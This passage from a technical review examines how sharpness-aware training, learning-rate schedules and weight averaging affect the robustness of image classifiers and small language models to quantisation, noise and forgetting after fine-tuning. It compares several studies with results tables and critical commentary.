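They tested the method on the eight tasks of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, with 8-bit activations and three training runs per task. The full-precision model averages 81.8 across the eight main scores. The averages for the rounded models are:

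| Bits per weight | LSQ | SQuAT | Gain | Largest gain on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

These gains are smaller than the 1% given in the paper's abstract and the 2% in its results discussion. SQuAT scored at least as high as LSQ on every task at every precision, but some differences were within the variation between runs. For example, on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, the gain at 2 bits was 0.5 points, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7.

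Only the 2-bit models fell below full precision on average, by 1.0 point with LSQ and 0.4 with SQuAT. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune a full-precision model with SAM, so SQuAT's advantage could again come from better generalisation. Na and colleagues' results for full-size BERT are some evidence against that explanation, because SAM raised the average on the same eight tasks by only about 0.15 points over Adam. SAM may therefore help BERT more when the weights are rounded, though the two studies used different training recipes and test data.

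### Flatter models, better calibration data and better rounding rules

Post-training quantisation usually includes a calibration stage, which runs sample inputs through the original and rounded networks and adjusts the rounding until their outputs match closely. Accuracy can therefore improve because the original network is flatter, the calibration data are better, or the rounding rule is better.

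In *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models*, Xia, Pang and Sabir (2026) changed the network but kept the calibration images and the rounding rule the same. Their method, ETBQ, continues training at full precision while adding noise to the weights and activations. The noise has the same mean and spread as the rounding errors in each group of weights. Each weight perturbation is a new sample minus the previous one, so a non-zero average error does not push the weights steadily in one direction. ETBQ then averages the weights from the later epochs.

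The results for ImageNet, with a rounding method called QDrop, separate clean accuracy from the drop. Each pair gives the ordinary network first and the tuned network second:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop: 4-bit weights and activations | Drop: 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations | Drop: 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.77, 69.64 | 1.94, 1.18 | 5.91, 5.02 | 18.15, 17.58 |
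| ResNet-50 | 76.13, 76.45 | 1.84, 1.10 | 5.40, 4.57 | 17.07, 16.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88, 71.60 | 13.31, 6.79 | 30.77, 21.96 | 65.76, 62.69 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so most of the benefit is robustness. It is less clear that the noise produced this robustness, because the ordinary networks did not get the 80 extra epochs, and on ImageNet the noise was only 5% as strong as the estimated rounding error. On CIFAR-100, with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, weight averaging without any noise reduced the accuracy ResNet-18 lost to rounding from 2.93 points to 1.57. The full method lost 1.75 points but was more accurate after rounding than averaging alone, at 78.06% against 77.22%.

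ETBQ also lowered ResNet-18's largest Hessian eigenvalue on CIFAR-100 from 347 to 55 and the trace from 9,061 to 2,359. That is a 74% reduction in the trace, but the accuracy drop shrank by only 40%. Xia and colleagues present the link between flatness and rounding as a correlation. They did not test SAM, so the study supports flattening a network before rounding but does not show that SAM is a good way to do it.

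Dung, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization*, changed the calibration data instead. Their method generates artificial images for cases where privacy or other restrictions rule out using the original ones. They want calibration on these images to leave the rounded network in a flat region of the loss on real images. Their derivation suggests choosing artificial images whose gradients match those of real images. Since the real images are unavailable, they match each artificial image's gradient with those of its neighbours.

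"Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-Shot Quantization" reports higher accuracy than earlier methods at low precision on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The method targets the sharpness of the mismatch between the outputs of the original and quantised networks. Its derivation relies on a single calibration step and only the last layer's Hessian. The original network does not become flatter, so the gain comes from better calibration data.

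The rounding rule can matter more than tuning the network before quantisation. For example, suppose two weights are both 0.14, their inputs are both 1 and the step is 0.1. Rounding each weight to the nearest level changes their sum from 0.28 to 0.2. Rounding one up and the other down gives 0.3, which is much closer. AdaRound, one of the methods that Xia and colleagues compared, learns which way to round each weight. On CIFAR-100, the same SGD-trained MobileNetV2 with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations reached 41.6% accuracy with AdaRound and 68.1% with QDrop. Tuning the network before quantising it raised the QDrop result by only 0.9 points.

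Sharpness can also guide the rounding procedure. Dung and colleagues describe a 2023 method, Bit-Shrinking, that gradually lowers the number of bits while keeping the sharpness of the intermediate networks below a threshold.

### Why rounding differs from Gaussian noise

Rounding and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation can raise the loss by the same amount on average, but a network that withstands one may not withstand the other. Rounding moves an unclipped weight by at most half a step, while the noise moves about 8% of the weights further than that. A network whose loss stays flat for half a step and then rises steeply is therefore safe under rounding but not under the noise.

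Rounding errors also depend on the weights. A weight that already lies on a rounding level has no error, so even a very sharp network can be quantised without losing accuracy if all its weights lie on such levels. Quantisation-aware training can move weights to levels that together give a low loss without making the network any flatter, so Gaussian noise would still damage it.

Finally, rounding errors are constant, so an engineer can measure them before deployment and choose roundings whose errors cancel, as in the example of the two weights. Noise that changes each time the weights are read cannot be corrected this way.

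A Gaussian still describes the spread of rounding errors fairly well at moderate precision. Xia and colleagues compared the central 98% of ResNet-18's rounding errors with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. On a normalised scale, the typical mismatch was below 0.02 at 4 bits and about 0.10 at 2 bits. This comparison did not test how the errors depend on the weights.

Protsenko and colleagues train two copies of each weight, keep them at least about one rounding step apart and compute the loss at random points between them. They then round the midpoint. In effect, this is noise-injection training with bounded, uniform noise about as large as the rounding error. With 4-bit weights, their ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.49% to 69.64%, while the ordinary network's fell to 1.79%. The method uses neither SAM nor the straight-through gradient.

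Robustness to rounding does not reliably carry over to noise. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with quantisation-aware training and added Gaussian noise to the layers' outputs. They measured the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. For LeNet-5, a small network, this level was 0.286 at full precision and 0.242 with 8-bit training that set the activation steps separately. With one fixed activation step of 8 throughout, it rose to 1.057, but large fixed steps reduced clean accuracy. Coarse steps probably push the network to use larger outputs, which makes the same noise relatively smaller. Noise-injection training gave the best robustness overall, especially in more complex networks. These results may differ for noise on the weights, since the tests added noise to activations.

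## Language-model pretraining experiments and observations of public checkpoints

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model and often round its weights too, so its robustness to those changes can matter more than its score beforehand. One study found that pretraining with SAM made small language models much more robust, while another found only slight gains. Researchers have also measured how rounding affects public checkpoints, the saved weights that some developers release from successive points in training. Those measurements show when ordinary training makes a model fragile, but none of the models was trained with SAM.

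These studies measure damage as a rise in loss or in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A 0.1 rise in loss therefore increases perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting perplexity.

### SAM throughout pretraining

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights, following the design of OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They trained on between 4 and 192 billion tokens of web text, and compared AdamW alone with AdamW plus SAM at a radius of 0.05. Both methods used the learning rates that worked best for AdamW, a choice that favours AdamW. SAM used twice as much computation for the same number of tokens. Spending the extra computation on longer AdamW training would probably not have closed the gap in robustness, because the AdamW models became more fragile the longer they trained.

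Before any weight change, the SAM models had about the same loss as the AdamW models or a slightly higher one, so better generalisation cannot explain SAM's advantage in these experiments.

After 24 billion tokens of training, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss of the 60-million-weight model by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. The damage grew with further training, and at the largest token budgets it was two to three times as large with AdamW as with SAM. If each extra bit quarters the damage, as the rounding formula predicts, using SAM instead of AdamW reduced the damage by as much as adding 0.5 to 0.8 bits of precision would.

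The damage may have grown partly because the learning rate fell, as well as because training was longer. Watts and colleagues lowered the peak learning rate as the budget increased, from 0.001 at 12 and 24 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, and their other experiments link lower learning rates to greater fragility. The comparison at each budget is still fair because SAM and AdamW used the same rate, but SAM's growing lead across budgets may partly reflect the falling rate.

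Adding Gaussian noise to each layer also raised the loss less in the SAM models, and the difference was again greatest at the highest budgets. The noise had a norm between 0.9% and 2.5% of the norm of the layer's weight vector.

This is a mild test, since even the strongest noise changes a typical weight by only 2.5%. By comparison, the error from 4-bit rounding is about 11% of a typical weight, if the largest weight in a block is 2.7 times the typical size and the rounding step is a seventh of the largest weight. In the image-classifier tests, SAM had already fallen behind noise injection at σ = 0.05, which changed a typical weight by roughly 20%. Watts and colleagues did not train any model with injected noise, so their results do not show whether SAM or noise injection suits language models better.

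### Forgetting after fine-tuning

To measure forgetting, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five datasets covering code (StarCoder), mathematics (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions (Tülu-3) and music (MusicPile). They tried dozens of learning rates and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task.

SAM's largest reported gain over AdamW was for the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code raised that model's loss on web text by about 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and 0.1 after SAM pretraining, which is 80% less forgetting. The gain was also large for fine-tuning on MusicPile. It was smallest for Tülu-3, probably because that dataset most resembles the pretraining text. For fine-tuning on code, the gain grew with the number of pretraining tokens. At 800 pretraining tokens per weight, it was larger for the 60- and 150-million-weight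 models than for the 20-million-weight one.

Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This is good evidence that SAM does more than slow training down, which could itself reduce forgetting because AdamW models stopped early are also less fragile. As the pretraining loss of the AdamW models fell to about 3.43, they became more fragile when fine-tuned on code, music and StackMathQA, while the SAM models kept improving throughout the range tested. The comparison covered only fine-tuning, not rounding or noise.

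SAM's benefit also adds to that of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to weights that matter for the original data. After fine-tuning with this method on code or music, SAM-pretrained models had forgotten less than AdamW-pretrained models.

### Curvature along the fine-tuning update

Watts and colleagues then checked whether curvature could explain the reduced forgetting. For 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, they compared the observed loss with the loss that a quadratic approximation predicted for the actual weight update.

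The loss predicted from curvature usually exceeded the observed loss. The prediction was close for models pretrained on few tokens but much too high for those pretrained on many, and it was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models. Curvature therefore gives a rough upper limit on forgetting, so reducing curvature should help. But the limit is loosest at large token budgets, where SAM helped most.

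Curvature along the update rose with the number of pretraining tokens for both methods, but with SAM it was lower and rose more slowly. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss along the update rather than by making the update shorter. Their measurements support the flattening but do not rule out an effect of shorter updates, because they divide out the update's length. The measured curvature also depends partly on the direction of the fine-tuning update, which differs between models.

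The analysis does not test their expectation that small-batch SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian, which matters more for noise and rounding.

### SAM in the last phase of pretraining

Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only at the end. Watts and colleagues used SAM only during this decay, the last 10% of training. For the 60-million-weight model, this kept much of SAM's benefit when the model was fine-tuned on code and reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding. Using SAM only in this phase adds about 10% to the computation.

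They also tried late SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights. Starting from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, they trained one copy with AdamW and another with SAM for 50 billion more tokens while the learning rate decayed. They then rounded both copies to 4 bits with NF4, a format whose 16 levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

As reported earlier, SAM reduced the loss of benchmark score by 40%. The average covers ten benchmarks, and one of them, the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, accounts for most of the difference:

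| Score | AdamW: before rounding | AdamW: after | SAM: before rounding | SAM: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

After rounding, the SAM model was ahead on seven benchmarks, level on two and behind on one. Its leads and deficits add up to 17.1 points, 13.6 of which come from GSM8K. Without GSM8K, the 40% reduction shrinks to about 17%. GSM8K may be a sensitive test, since one wrong step can spoil a long calculation. But Watts and colleagues trained only one model with each method, so chance could also have affected the size of the difference.

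Late SAM reduced forgetting by 22% after fine-tuning on StackMathQA, by 31% after MetaMath (another mathematics dataset) and by 35% after Tülu-3. It did not help on MusicPile, although one passage of the paper describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets. MusicPile had been among the datasets with the largest gains in the small models, so small-model results may not predict which tasks will benefit in larger models.

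### Higher learning rates as an alternative

Raising the learning rate may also make a model flatter, without computing a second gradient. In a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step lands further away than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, so tripling the learning rate cuts this limit to a third. In practice, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian often rises until it hovers near the limit, which is called the edge of stability. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so its limit applies to the rescaled curvature.

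Watts and colleagues varied AdamW's peak learning rate for the 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens. A rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss. Higher rates, up to the maximum tried of 0.003, reduced forgetting on code, curvature along the fine-tuning update and damage from 4-bit rounding.

Shortening the final decay had a similar effect. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting for the same fine-tuning loss. Decaying over the last 10% did better than 20% under 4-bit rounding.

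These results make it harder to judge whether SAM is worth the extra compute. Watts and colleagues trained their SAM models at learning rates chosen to minimise AdamW's pretraining loss, and at 192 billion tokens the chosen rate was a tenth of the highest one tried. SAM might add little at a higher rate, or the benefits of SAM and a higher rate might combine. A fair test would tune each method's learning rate for the loss after rounding or fine-tuning.

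### Smaller gains in the SOMA study

Geetika and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they tested SOMA, their cheaper sharpness-aware method for Muon, and other SAM variants. They started from the released weights of Pythia-70M and GPT-2, which have 70 and 124 million weights, and continued pretraining on educational web text. They then rounded the models to 4 bits. Each result is an average over three training runs:

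| Training | Pythia-70M: perplexity before | Pythia-70M: after | Pythia-70M: rise (%) | GPT-2: rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12 | 3.55 |
| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46 | 3.58 |
| SGD | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46 | 4.46 |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56 | 4.53 |
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96 | 3.98 |
| Muon with SOMA | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55 | 3.96 |
| Muon with FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20 | 3.42 |

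FP-SOMA is a version of SOMA that computes a fresh gradient for the ascent step. On Pythia-70M, SAM reduced the damage under AdamW by more than the variation between runs, but it did not help under SGD. About half of its lead over AdamW after rounding already existed before rounding.

On GPT-2, SAM made no difference under AdamW. FP-SOMA's perplexity rose by a smaller percentage than Muon's only because it started higher, and the two models' perplexities were almost equal after rounding (23.86 and 23.87).

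SAM reduced the rounding damage to Pythia-70M, measured as the increase in loss, from 0.105 to 0.099, or about 6%. In the experiments by Watts and colleagues, it reduced the damage to a model of similar size by about 40% at 24 billion tokens.

The most obvious difference is the amount of SAM training. Geetika and colleagues trained Pythia-70M with SAM for 1,400 steps on about 0.36 billion tokens, after its developers had already pretrained it at length. Watts and colleagues trained their 60-million-weight model with SAM for about 73,000 steps on 19 billion tokens, even when they used SAM only in the last 10% of pretraining. Wen and colleagues' analysis suggests that each SAM step moves the weights only very slightly towards flatter regions, so 1,400 steps may be too few, although their theorems do not cover AdamW.

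The rounding method is another possible reason, though the short training seems more likely. Geetika and colleagues used AWQ, which runs sample text through the model to find the most important weights and scales them so that they lose less in rounding. AWQ may have prevented most of the damage, leaving little for SAM to prevent. But the damage to the AdamW model was still 0.105, not far below the 0.14 that Watts and colleagues found at 24 billion tokens, although the studies also used different data and starting points. Geetika and colleagues also chose the radius by validation loss in short trial runs, so a different radius might have given more robustness.

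Their forgetting test varies the optimiser used for fine-tuning, so it addresses a different question. On GPT-2, FP-SOMA forgot 16% less than Muon on average, mostly because it forgot less when learning code. On Pythia-70M, the Muon-based methods forgot about equally. Ordinary AdamW forgot far less than any Muon-based method on both models. The paper says that every run began from the same AdamW-trained model, but the starting losses differ between optimisers. The test did not include SAM with AdamW, so its results do not conflict with those of Watts and colleagues.

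### An audit of 154 checkpoints

Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, looked for the point in training at which a model becomes fragile. He rounded all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights, without using sample text to repair the errors. The rises in perplexity are in per cent, and the last column converts both to rises in loss and divides the 4-bit one by the 8-bit one:

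| Training step | Perplexity before rounding | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 8 bits | Ratio of loss rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 35.7 | 9.1 | 0.04 | about 220 |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 0.11 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0 | 0.20 | about 190 |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4 | 0.56 | about 170 |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1 | 0.79 | about 230 |

Over the second half of training, the 4-bit model became nearly useless while the unrounded model hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only the unrounded model's perplexity would have missed the decline.

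Armstrong argues that flatness does not protect a model from rounding, and that a model whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is near zero can still fail badly at 4 bits. But the study did not measure the Hessian, so its checkpoints provide no evidence that a flat model failed. Its only statistic on the shape of the weight distribution is kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme weights are. None of the checkpoints came from SAM training, so the audit does not test SAM either.

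Armstrong also infers that the problem is specific to the 16 levels of 4-bit rounding, since 8-bit rounding did little damage. Armstrong reasons that a general rise in curvature should have harmed the 8-bit model as well.

The damage from 8-bit rounding rose about sevenfold between training steps 70,000 and 143,000, but stayed below 1% because it started so low. At the end of training, rounding raised the loss by 1.82 at 4 bits and 0.0079 at 8 bits, a ratio of 231. The quadratic formula predicts a ratio of 289 when the rounding steps cover the same range, so ordinary curvature would produce a large gap between 4 and 8 bits.

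The figure of 289 does not apply exactly, because Armstrong used different schemes at the two precisions. At 4 bits, each group of 128 weights had its own step, while at 8 bits a whole row shared one. For normally distributed weights in rows of 768, the 4-bit step would be about 13 times as wide as the 8-bit one, giving a predicted ratio of about 170. Some of the observed ratios are higher than this and others are lower. A loss rise of 1.82 is also far too large for the quadratic approximation to be reliable, so the agreement is only rough.

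Curvature may not be the full explanation, because the loss increase from 4-bit rounding grew about seventeenfold over the same period. The difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit results could come partly from the rounding schemes. Kurtosis peaked around step 87,000 and then fell sharply, which means extreme weights became rarer. This would narrow the 8-bit steps more than the 4-bit ones, since one extreme weight widens the step for a whole row at 8 bits but only for a group of 128 weights at 4 bits. The falling kurtosis supports Armstrong's conclusion that a build-up of extreme weights did not cause the collapse.

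He also suggests that the collapse began because the unrounded model had stopped improving, not because the learning rate was falling. Perplexity reached its minimum of 33.4 at step 77,000, when the learning rate was still half its maximum, and the damage from 4-bit rounding began growing faster soon afterwards. But the learning rate fell throughout this period, so we cannot separate the two causes using one training run.

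Armstrong tested other schedules by continuing training from step 70,000 for 30,000 steps, with three runs per schedule. The final 4-bit rise was 12.3% with the original schedule and 16.7% with repeated restarts at the full learning rate. A third schedule alternated short bursts at five times the maximum rate with longer calm periods. Its 4-bit rise averaged 5.3% during the calm periods, compared with 7.7% for the original schedule over the same stretch of training.

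Training with the bursts gave a smaller rise but a worse final unrounded perplexity, 76.0 compared with 44.0 under the original schedule. Both are much worse than the 33.7 at which all the runs began, probably because each step used only about 8,000 tokens instead of the original two million. The continued runs also did not reproduce the collapse in the original training, which had reached a 47.0% rise by the same step. They are therefore weak evidence of how schedules affect full-scale training.

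### Learning-rate decay and weight averaging

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, examined six families of public models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits, mainly with GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded.

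SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, shows the pattern most clearly. After an early increase, the damage from rounding stayed roughly level over about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate began to fall. In OLMo-2 models, damage grew slowly while the learning rate decayed slowly, then quickly during the steep final decay. AWQ and another common rounding method gave similar trends, so the pattern was not specific to GPTQ.

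Public models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own 160-million-weight model. They trained it at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage regardless of how many tokens the model had seen before the rate was lowered. They argue that earlier studies blamed longer training for fragility that came mostly from the learning-rate schedule. The same objection could apply to the growth in damage that Watts and colleagues found, because they used lower learning rates at larger budgets.

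Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the Hessian. At a constant learning rate, the largest eigenvalue rose early in training while the others stayed small and the trace remained stable. When the learning rate fell, the 25 largest eigenvalues all increased, and the trace rose abruptly as the damage from rounding increased. This fits the rounding formula, in which the trace determines the average damage, and casts doubt on Armstrong's assumption that curvature is near zero late in training.

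Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage from rounding. Models trained at rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar loss before rounding, but the one trained at 0.003 had lower loss afterwards. Rounding moved the weights of the high-rate models further, yet their loss rose less because they lay in flatter regions. More weight decay also helped, though less than a higher learning rate.

Averaging weights from several checkpoints offers some of the benefits of learning-rate decay without making the model as sensitive to rounding as decay does. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a low-loss region, and averaging cancels much of this movement. The averaged 160-million-parameter model did worse in full precision than models whose learning rate had decayed, but it had a lower loss than all of them after 3-bit rounding. Averaging the final weights of several OLMo-2 runs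 also gave a model that rounding damaged less than any of the models averaged.

An averaged model can also lag behind the latest checkpoint, because older checkpoints have learned less. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between lag and noise. For an average of the last five checkpoints, equal weighting gives a mean age of two checkpoints and leaves 20% of the variance from random jumps. Weighting them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from newest to oldest lowers the mean age to 1.33 but leaves 24% of the variance.

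According to one of the two studies of weight averaging, coarser rounding makes removing noise more important relative to keeping recent progress. On OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, the ranking of equal weighting and recency weighting reversed between 4 and 2 bits. The best average therefore depends on how the developer plans to round the model. Neither study compared averaging with SAM, although averaging takes much less compute.
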